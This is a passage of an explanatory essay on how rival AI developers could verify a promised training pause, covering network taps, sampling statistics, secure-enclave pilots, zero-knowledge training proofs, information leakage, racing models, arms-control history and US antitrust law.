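There is a bigger gap in checking a pause, because most of the traffic from a training run stays inside the data centre. A could train for six weeks and send almost nothing past the taps. Taps on the internal network would catch this, but that network carries far more data. The verifier could also check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done in the time. This accounting method is badly needed for a pause, but it is still in development and is the least finished part of the design. Another option is to fill the machines' memory with random data and check that they still hold it, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens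 of minutes for a unit's working memory and hours for its disks.

Cankaya's targets are for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration tap. Nobody had tested one when they wrote.

### How many samples are enough

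The verifier can't rerun everything, but it doesn't have to. If a share *p* of the recorded segments contains forbidden work and the verifier checks *n* segments at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 1%. Each check then has a 99% chance of missing A, and 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier catches A about 95% of the time. If *p* is 0.1%, the same 300 checks catch A only 26% of the time.

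| Segments checked | 10% forbidden | 1% forbidden | 0.1% forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The total number of segments makes practically no difference, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

Suppose A has 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In six weeks they do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 1% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁴. Restarting A's main training run would use far more than 1%, so 30 checks would probably expose it. A small but valuable job, such as a short round of reinforcement learning on a model that has already finished pretraining, is harder to find.

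In the earlier example, A and B each had to notice cheating within 13 days. If 0.1% of segments are forbidden and the verifier checks 300 segments a day, it has a 26% chance of detecting the cheating on the first day and a 98% chance by the thirteenth.

All of this assumes that the verifier has taps on every relevant computer. The 1% is a share of the recorded segments, so if A trains its model in a building without taps, that share is zero and the verifier will find nothing, however many segments it checks.

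The calculation also assumes that A can't predict which segments the verifier will choose, that the verifier always recognises forbidden work, and that each segment represents about the same amount of computing. Segments of network traffic may not meet this last condition, because a training run sends so little traffic outside. If 1% of segments contain forbidden work and the verifier recognises it only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting any, instead of 95%.

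The same calculation applies to false alarms. If technical faults prevent 0.1% of A's legitimate segments from reproducing, 300 checks have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn its usual faults, and to agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

A modest chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In the first payoff table, A gained 2 by racing while B slowed. To cancel that gain, the penalty has to be 2.1 on the same scale if the chance of getting caught is 95%, and 7.7 if it is 26%.

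### Secure enclaves and the OpenMined pilot

The chips themselves can also report what they did. This requires a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. As the enclave starts up, the chip hashes each layer of software and uses the secret to sign the results, producing a statement called an attestation. An outsider compares the hashes with the expected ones before sending any data.

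A matching hash is informative only if the outsider knows what the software does. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone can build the program from it and get the same hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that users must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude against them.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They wanted to find out whether an evaluator could test a company's model without seeing the model and without the company seeing the questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial.

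Each organisation put its material on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher could use the made-up versions to write the test code. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using an NVIDIA H100 chip, received the real model and questions over encrypted connections. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

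The set-up hid the model's weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. It did not hide the test code or the model's architecture. But neither side put real secrets in the enclave. GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and run it, and that agreeing took much longer than running it. It didn't show that either would trust the enclave with anything valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed this central milestone.

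A second pilot used real secrets. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way, using unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes gaps in the test. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI, the research institute that ran the MLCommons test, knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Because the test ran on Google's cloud, the evaluators had to trust Google, the company under test, at several points. B would be unwise to accept the same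 terms from A. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would reduce how much B has to trust A.

Enclaves can also have security flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in one system, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current enclaves, and warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing.

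Both pilots could help A prove that its model scored 176, but in a pause A would have to prove that it had stopped training. For that, it would need enclaves that logged everything its chips ran.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

If A promised to stay below a computing limit instead of pausing, it might want to prove that a training run followed a declared plan and used no more operations than declared. A zero-knowledge proof could do this in principle without revealing the data or the model. But Baker and colleagues estimated that the proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training, according to a later paper that disputes their conclusion. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

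The later paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), argues that the problem lies in how existing systems construct their proofs. These systems translate the whole computation into a different kind of arithmetic and prove every operation. Under the new proposal, A would publish hashes of its training plan, data and starting weights, and then of intermediate results at every step. Network taps would record the messages between machines. When the auditor picked a step, A would rerun it on ordinary chips, and the proof would cover only a random sample of the arithmetic in that step.

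Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly because the chips would have to calculate in an exactly repeatable way. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 500,000 refers to proving the training with existing methods. The 2–10% covers A's overhead during training but not the work of producing the proofs, and it is partly projected from tests with a much smaller model on eight chips. The proposal lists 13 open problems, and some common ways of splitting a model between chips would currently lose 64–89% of their communication speed.

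The older judgement still holds for anything A could use in 2026, but the limit no longer looks permanent. More seriously, the new design covers only the pretraining of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which A would probably turn to if a limit applied only to pretraining.

A proof that a developer carried out one training run as declared also doesn't show that there were no others. During a pause there is no declared run to prove, so proofs about inference might be more useful. One existing system takes 803 seconds on one older chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, in a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 10,800 randomly chosen requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the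 rules. Proving as many requests for a model 100 times larger would take about 1,000 chips, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has in tests so far.

### Comparing the main approaches

Cankaya's evaluation room is a small version of an older idea, the mutually trusted data centre. A would rerun samples of its work in a separate facility that both sides trust to report accurately and leak nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, proposes "digital perimeters". Cankaya and colleagues describe these as committing to all of a cluster's traffic so that a verifier can check it later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls trusted facilities for reruns "a tall order" and recommends starting work on them early.

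Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance of all three missing it would be 12.5%. A flaw that affected two layers at once would raise that chance.

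The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Their success depends on how many employees know about the cheating and how loyal those employees are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around the technical layers until research on them advances substantially.

| Approach | What it can prove | What stays private | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
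| MIRI's taps and reruns | Sampled traffic came from permitted work | Everything except hashes and verdicts | Target of under 10% of hardware cost | Working draft; a few months for a demonstration tap |
| Secure enclaves | Which software handled the data | Data and weights, and some code | Under 5% of computing speed | Small pilots in 2024 and 2026 |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Declared work gives the recorded results | Everything except the verdict, if the facility is secure | A separate secure cluster | Needs early development; no firm date |
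| Six layers | The same facts in several independent ways | Depends on the layer | Depends on the layer | People-based layers soonest; technical ones need more research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | A declared run followed its plan | Data, weights and architecture | 2–10% of training cost, plus the proofs | About 36 months to a proof of concept |

A and B could use simpler checks sooner. Training makes a cluster's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which a meter outside the chips can detect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that the best attempt to hide training among ordinary inference escaped detection about one time in seven after a day. It also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, which would be a serious drawback for A in a six-week pause. Other methods look less dependable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports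 that software can identify AI training from power, network and chip measurements with 95% accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

Another option is to limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. The slow links can carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger amount of data that a big training run needs to move. Inspectors would have to visit, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

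The simplest check is to turn the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort for governments that don't trust any monitoring system, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the hardware has no power. Turning the chips off would end all income from inference on them. A could reduce this loss by turning off only its training cluster. If that cluster had 50,000 chips worth $2 an hour each, six idle weeks would cost about $100 million.

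### Undeclared computers

None of these checks would reveal a data centre that A had kept secret. High electricity use or unusual heat in satellite images could reveal a large site, but small sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats sites equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips as detectable, but acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

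A hidden site just below the detectable size could still do enough computing to train a large model. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in six weeks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. The hidden site could do that many in under four months, well within the two years of A's promise. A could also spread the work over several smaller sites.

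*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips, because only a few companies make them. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but it works only if inspectors have access to the data centres and know how many chips there should be.

A company would find it harder than a government to hide a data centre. A's auditor could compare the company's chip purchases, electricity bills and payments to cloud companies with its list of declared sites. The auditor would also need to ask about partners and subsidiaries, since A could have someone else rent the chips. If A's government were helping it cheat, these records would be much less reliable, and B would have to depend more on whistleblowers and intelligence.

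### Better algorithms and capability thresholds

Even a perfect record of A's computing would not show how much its researchers had learned. Unless the promise also ruled it out, they could spend the pause improving A's methods on paper or in small experiments. If A's training methods kept tripling in efficiency each year, even during the pause, A could get about 14% more from the same chips when it restarted after six weeks. Baker and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to make violations easier over time, so a fixed computing limit can't prevent a given capability indefinitely.

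The record also can't show whether A's model has reached 180, so somebody still has to run the index. But it can help confirm that the reviewer is testing the right model. If A has to register a hash of the model's weights at regular points in training, the reviewer can check that the model it tests has one of those hashes. A then couldn't submit a weaker model in its place, unless it trained the stronger one on computers the verifier didn't know about.

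## Limiting what the arrangement gives away

Each check that makes A's promise more believable also reveals a little more about A to someone. A power meter that can confirm a pause can also show when the next large training run starts. B needs to know whether A will stop, but it would be just as interested in when A's next model is coming, and checks tend to reveal both.

### What outsiders can notice

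A's secrets can get out in three ways. B can infer them from public information, such as a postponed launch. An employee, auditor or official who knows them can disclose them. A thief can steal them from A's computers or the auditor's. Encryption makes theft harder but doesn't stop an engineer from talking to a reporter. Neither encryption nor a confidentiality agreement stops B from noticing that a report is a week late.

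Inference is easy to overlook because nobody has to break a rule.

| What B notices | What B may infer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A registers a seal | A has made a promise | A is copying its competitors |
| A replaces its seal | A has changed its level, perhaps because a model is close to it | A lawyer corrected the wording |
| A report is late | A and the auditor disagree about a score | Someone was ill |
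| The auditor asks for more access | A's latest score is close to its level | A has opened a new data centre |
| A stops training | A has reached its level | Faulty hardware or a security incident |
| A restarts | The reviewer has accepted A's safety measures, and a new model is coming | The pause became too expensive |

These inferences can be strong. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has just reached its level. Suppose also that a company in that position delivers its report late 60% of the time, since it might argue with its auditor, while other companies are late 5% of the time. If A's report is late, B can raise its estimate from 10% to 57% without reading the report.

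Details that reveal little on their own also reveal more when combined. Belfield points out that the length of a training run, the amount of computing it uses, the size of its dataset and the expected capability of the model should be roughly in proportion, so governments can check a company's figures against one another. A rival that knows three of these figures can use the same relationships to estimate the fourth.

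Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs. Even if each report contained only a statement about compliance, a series of them might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with electricity use, satellite images, hiring and publications, they might also reveal its development schedule. Daley adds that the monitored side must consider what a rival could learn by analysing old reports with future AI systems.

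### An example with ten levels

Hiding the threshold limits what B can infer from a report, but less than one might expect. Suppose we replace the index with a simpler scale from 1 to 10, and B thinks A's model is equally likely to be at any level. The auditor reports "crossed" if the model is at or above A's threshold and "not crossed" otherwise.

If B knows that the threshold is 7, "not crossed" rules out levels 7 to 10, which had a combined chance of 40%.

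Now suppose B knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10. A model at level 5 or below always produces "not crossed". A model at level 6 has an 80% chance of producing it, because four of the five possible thresholds are above level 6. The chance is 60% at level 7, 40% at level 8, 20% at level 9 and zero at level 10. The chances for all ten levels add up to 7, and those for levels 7 and above add up to 1.2. So after "not crossed", the chance that A is at level 7 or above is 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%.

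The same method works for "crossed". The chances rise from 20% at level 6 to 100% at level 10 and add up to 3. Levels 7 and above contribute 2.8 of that, or 93%.

| | Before the report | "Not crossed", threshold known | "Not crossed", threshold hidden | "Crossed", threshold known | "Crossed", threshold hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of level 7 or above | 40% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
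| Chance of level 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Average level | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

Hiding the threshold leaves B noticeably less certain after "not crossed", but makes little difference after "crossed". B's average estimate after "crossed" is slightly higher when the threshold is hidden, because a very strong model would have crossed any of the five possible thresholds. B also learns something about the threshold from "crossed". The chance that it is 6 rises from 20% to 33%, because a low threshold is easier to cross.

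Keeping the threshold secret helps more when reports are regular. Suppose A's model rises by one level between reports and the auditor then says "crossed" for the first time. The model must have just reached the threshold. If B knows that the threshold is 7, it now knows that the model is at exactly 7, but if B doesn't know the threshold, the model could still be at any of five levels. B would find the exact figure most useful at this point, when A is about to stop. The protection lasts only if nothing else reveals the score, so A shouldn't publish benchmark results for the same model that week.

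### Whether knowing more makes racing worse

How much A should worry about leaks depends on how B would react to them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that AI developers who know more about one another can take greater risks.

In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

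Suppose there are two teams, with *e* equal to 1 and *μ* equal to 2. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is as careful as the leader can be without giving the other team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80%.

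If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + *e*. The leader chooses 0.75, so the chance of a disaster is only 25%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5 instead of 1.3, a leader that knew this would take every precaution and the risk would be zero, but a leader that didn't know would still run a 25% risk. Knowing each other's capability therefore raises the risk when the teams are close and lowers it when they are far apart.

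The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average risks for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Frontier developers already know their own test scores, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Knowing each other's capabilities never makes teams safer when enmity is at its maximum, but it can when enmity is lower and capability matters less than risk-taking.

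This is because a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as *μ* grows. Teams that know every team's capability take big risks whenever the top two are close, which remains fairly common.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more favourable conclusion about openness by adding luck. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. In the newer model, two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

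*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

When *m* is very large, the results match the older model's. As *m* falls, cutting corners improves the odds less, and states that know they are close become careful again much faster than states that are guessing. In one set of calculations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. The main difference between the two papers is therefore how far luck can overturn a small lead.

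It is unclear which assumption suits frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as developers grow more certain of how to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and put more weight on speed. AI developers can predict fairly well what a larger training run will achieve, which suggests a high *m*. But they also repeatedly overtake one another, so it is not obvious that any of them can win the race permanently.

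The paper's historical cases are mixed on whether secrecy prevents a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was behind, and built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, even though it had learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four to its own 40. By contrast, the Soviet Union showed its real ability when it launched the Sputnik satellite, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since each has other possible explanations. Still, the missile case suggests that if A hides its scores, B may overestimate them.

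Neither model lets the competitors agree to stop, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm that sees its rival racing ahead can start racing too, and this threat is sometimes enough to keep both firms at the pace of safety research.

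If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, it can race in secret and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With a lag of six months and *g* at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed work. Whatever the lag, firms race when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint can last when the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk, restraint survives only if the lag is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag.

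Shortening the detection delay a little may not be enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other might never stop. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm waits to see the other stop first. Stopping early works again only when detection becomes fast enough.

The auditor should therefore tell B quickly whether A is complying, because A's promise would be of little use to B if B learned of a breach six months late. The auditor should say as little as possible about A's score, since B might cut corners to overtake A if it learned that A was two points ahead.

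### Why states have refused inspections

Governments have often failed to find inspections that reveal cheating without also revealing military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

Their model has one state that might build weapons and another that monitors it. Suppose that building weapons costs *k*, succeeds with probability *λ* before the next check, and is worth *G* if it succeeds. A deal gives the first state a benefit *S*, which it loses if it succeeds or if inspectors catch it trying, which they do with probability *τ*. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the state will comply if

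(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

For example, let *λ* be 0.1, *S* be 5 and *k* be 0.5. Inspectors then need to catch at least 22% of attempts if *G* is 20, and at least 67% if *G* is 40. These are the minimum levels of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by not arming.

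Iraq before the 2003 war is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. B could make the same mistake about A if the auditor reports that A has not given it enough access, which is one of the four sentences it is allowed to use. B would naturally suspect a breach, when A might only be guarding a new training method.

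Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. The great powers were able to limit large warships without inspectors because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide. A and B could also avoid part of this problem by choosing limits that each could check from outside, but they couldn't use satellites to check a score on a capability index.

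The most encouraging example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

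The auditor's agreed sentences would do much the same for A. However, the auditor still sees far more than it reports, and Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt that a third party is impartial or fear that an enemy has infiltrated it. Companies may tolerate more monitoring than Saddam did, because a leak would lose them money and market share but probably wouldn't get their leaders killed.

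Better technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that satellites and AI can make it easier both to monitor an agreement and to use the results for military advantage. Daley expects a vicious circle in AI agreements, in which fear of spying leads each side to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on science alone. They eventually agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

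Daley proposes "filterability" to slow the circle. Inspectors should be able to separate the fact they need from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The parties should also test how much a system reveals when someone asks it repeated questions or combines its answers with other data. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state and that some leakage is unavoidable.

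### Countermeasures and their costs

A fixed schedule is the easiest protection. The auditor sends a report of the same length on the same day every four weeks, whatever has happened, and visits A on dates they agreed a year before. B then can't learn anything from the timing, as long as A has no control over it. If A could still delay the reports, a schedule might give away more, because late reports would be rarer and so more informative. In the earlier example, if other companies were late only 1% of the time instead of 5%, a late report would raise the chance that A had reached its level to 87%.

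Waiting for the next scheduled report would delay news of a breach, so the auditor should report a breach immediately. An unscheduled message would reveal that something was wrong, but B is entitled to know that.

Delaying publication protects scores because they become less useful to B as A's models improve. If A's scores rise by two points a month, a score that A publishes six months late is 12 points out of date. B might still use it to estimate A's rate of progress, but couldn't plan a launch around it. However, the public also has to wait for the results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model at all. A long delay is easier to justify for the exact score than for the fact that a test took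 place.

Several developers could also publish a joint statement. If an auditor announced that one of five companies had reached its level, an outsider with no other information would give each of them a 20% chance of being the one. But a joint statement conceals something only when at least one company has reached its level, because "none of the five has reached its level" reveals as much about each company as five separate statements would. Even then, other signals may identify the company, particularly if the other four keep releasing models. A company that has kept its promise also gets no individual credit, so it has less reason to take part.

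Limiting the number of people who know the level reduces the risk of a leak. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 18% for ten people and 87% for 100. Even large companies with good lawyers can fail to keep such information secret. The press obtained OpenAI and Microsoft's private definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example. However, a smaller group is less likely to notice a mistake and easier for a dishonest chief executive to control. Few people need to know the level, which is a single number, but many more should know the rule that A must stop and see the evidence about whether it has.

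The auditor can add randomness to signals that B doesn't need. Suppose the auditor always asks for extra access when A's score is within ten points of its level, and B thinks there is a 10% chance of this in any four-week period. If the auditor never asks at other times, B can infer from a request that A's score is in that range. If the auditor also asks at random in a quarter of the other periods, a request raises B's estimate only from 10% to 31%. This adds about three unnecessary requests a year.

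Adding randomness to the answer itself is much less attractive. In the ten-level example with a known threshold of 7, suppose the auditor deliberately gave the wrong answer one time in ten. An answer of "crossed" would then leave a 14% chance that A was below the threshold. But A might have to explain a breach that never happened, and B could remove most of the uncertainty by comparing several reports. As Bagwell's model showed, even a small error rate can weaken B's reason to trust A in the first place.

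### The case against secrecy

All these measures help A keep information from B, but they can also keep it from people who might help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

He expects companies to hide such a system for months, for fear of a public backlash, government intervention and faster competition. He guessed that the usual gap between a new capability and its announcement was already three to nine months. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Nobody else would be able to correct their mistakes, and if they were right and the AI obeyed them, they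 would have enormous power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race more intense. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what American companies were doing. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, well-resourced spies could learn what A is keeping secret while voters, academics and most of A's own staff remain unaware of it.

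He doesn't want companies to publish their models' weights, because terrorists could use them. He suggests that once a model reaches a stated benchmark score, its developer should publish its best internal results. It should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, publish its argument that they are safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public without approval. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the models and the safety arguments.

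One commenter objected that the disclosures would speed up other American companies and developers of open models, which don't have spies as the Soviet Union did. These competitors could see which research directions work, raise money more easily, and train their own models on the outputs of better ones. A second commenter replied that this explains why no company would disclose alone, but that a rule for every company should be judged by its overall effect. That would depend on whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety, and whether this would outweigh the benefit of more people understanding the danger. The second commenter also suspected that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public, without a credible source, can dismiss it as hype.

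Critics also objected that researchers might misuse the models. Supporters answered that a company could monitor 10,000 people closely, and that giving access to such a small group would pose less risk than a general release. A harder problem is that the most careful companies might be the most likely to comply, so their knowledge would reach reckless ones. A legal requirement would reduce this problem within one country, but not between countries.

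Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against hiding dangerous capabilities and weakest against hiding 180, the exact level at which A promised to stop. Outside researchers looking for a flaw in A's model would need access to the model and A's safety evidence, and knowing that level would help them little. But if A hid the whole arrangement, its own safety staff might not know about the promise, and then they couldn't object when managers broke it.

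A could also adapt his idea of disclosure at a stated score. It could keep the 180 private but promise that, if a model reached it, A would announce the pause, publish the results that caused it and invite outside researchers to study the model before training restarted. B would learn A's level at that point, when A was about to lose some of its lead anyway. A would probably have the most to lose from being open then, but outside help would also be most useful.

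## Making the commitment lawful and enforceable

If developers A and B stopped work under a shared plan, competition law might treat them as a cartel. Many of the measures that would make B trust A, such as a shared auditor, regular reports and a penalty for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that the two had conspired. A promise without these measures is legally safer, but gives B little reason to rely on it.

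### What counts as an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to stop competing does not break it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses a borderline case. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement.

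An agreement can exist without being written down or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each knew the plan involved the others and went along with it. But acting alike is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court rejected a complaint that described only parallel behaviour, which each company could have chosen independently.

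Two developers, A and B, could lawfully pause in the same week if each decided to do so independently after reading the same alarming research. If A wrote to B, "I'll stop if you stop", and both then stopped, a court would probably find an agreement. Even an unanswered offer is risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had suggested terms for ending a price war during a call with investors, and the FTC treated this as an invitation to collude without having to show that the rival accepted. A might run the same risk by publishing a conditional promise plainly aimed at B.

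### Why a joint pause can look like a limit on output

Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to produce less as illegal per se, as they do price-fixing. This means that the defendants can't defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits. Courts review most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the defendants can show a benefit to it, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

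A joint pause delays new models for customers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that if a court classes a pause as a bare limit on output, it is unlikely to accept any safety justification. The firm expects a court to look much more favorably on companies that invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable. But under that arrangement, B would not know whether A will ever stop.

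A and B could argue for case-by-case review. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to condemn an agreement automatically because they had little experience of its type, or because the product could not exist without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Companies can sell AI models without pausing together, so A and B would do better to argue that their type of agreement is new to the courts.

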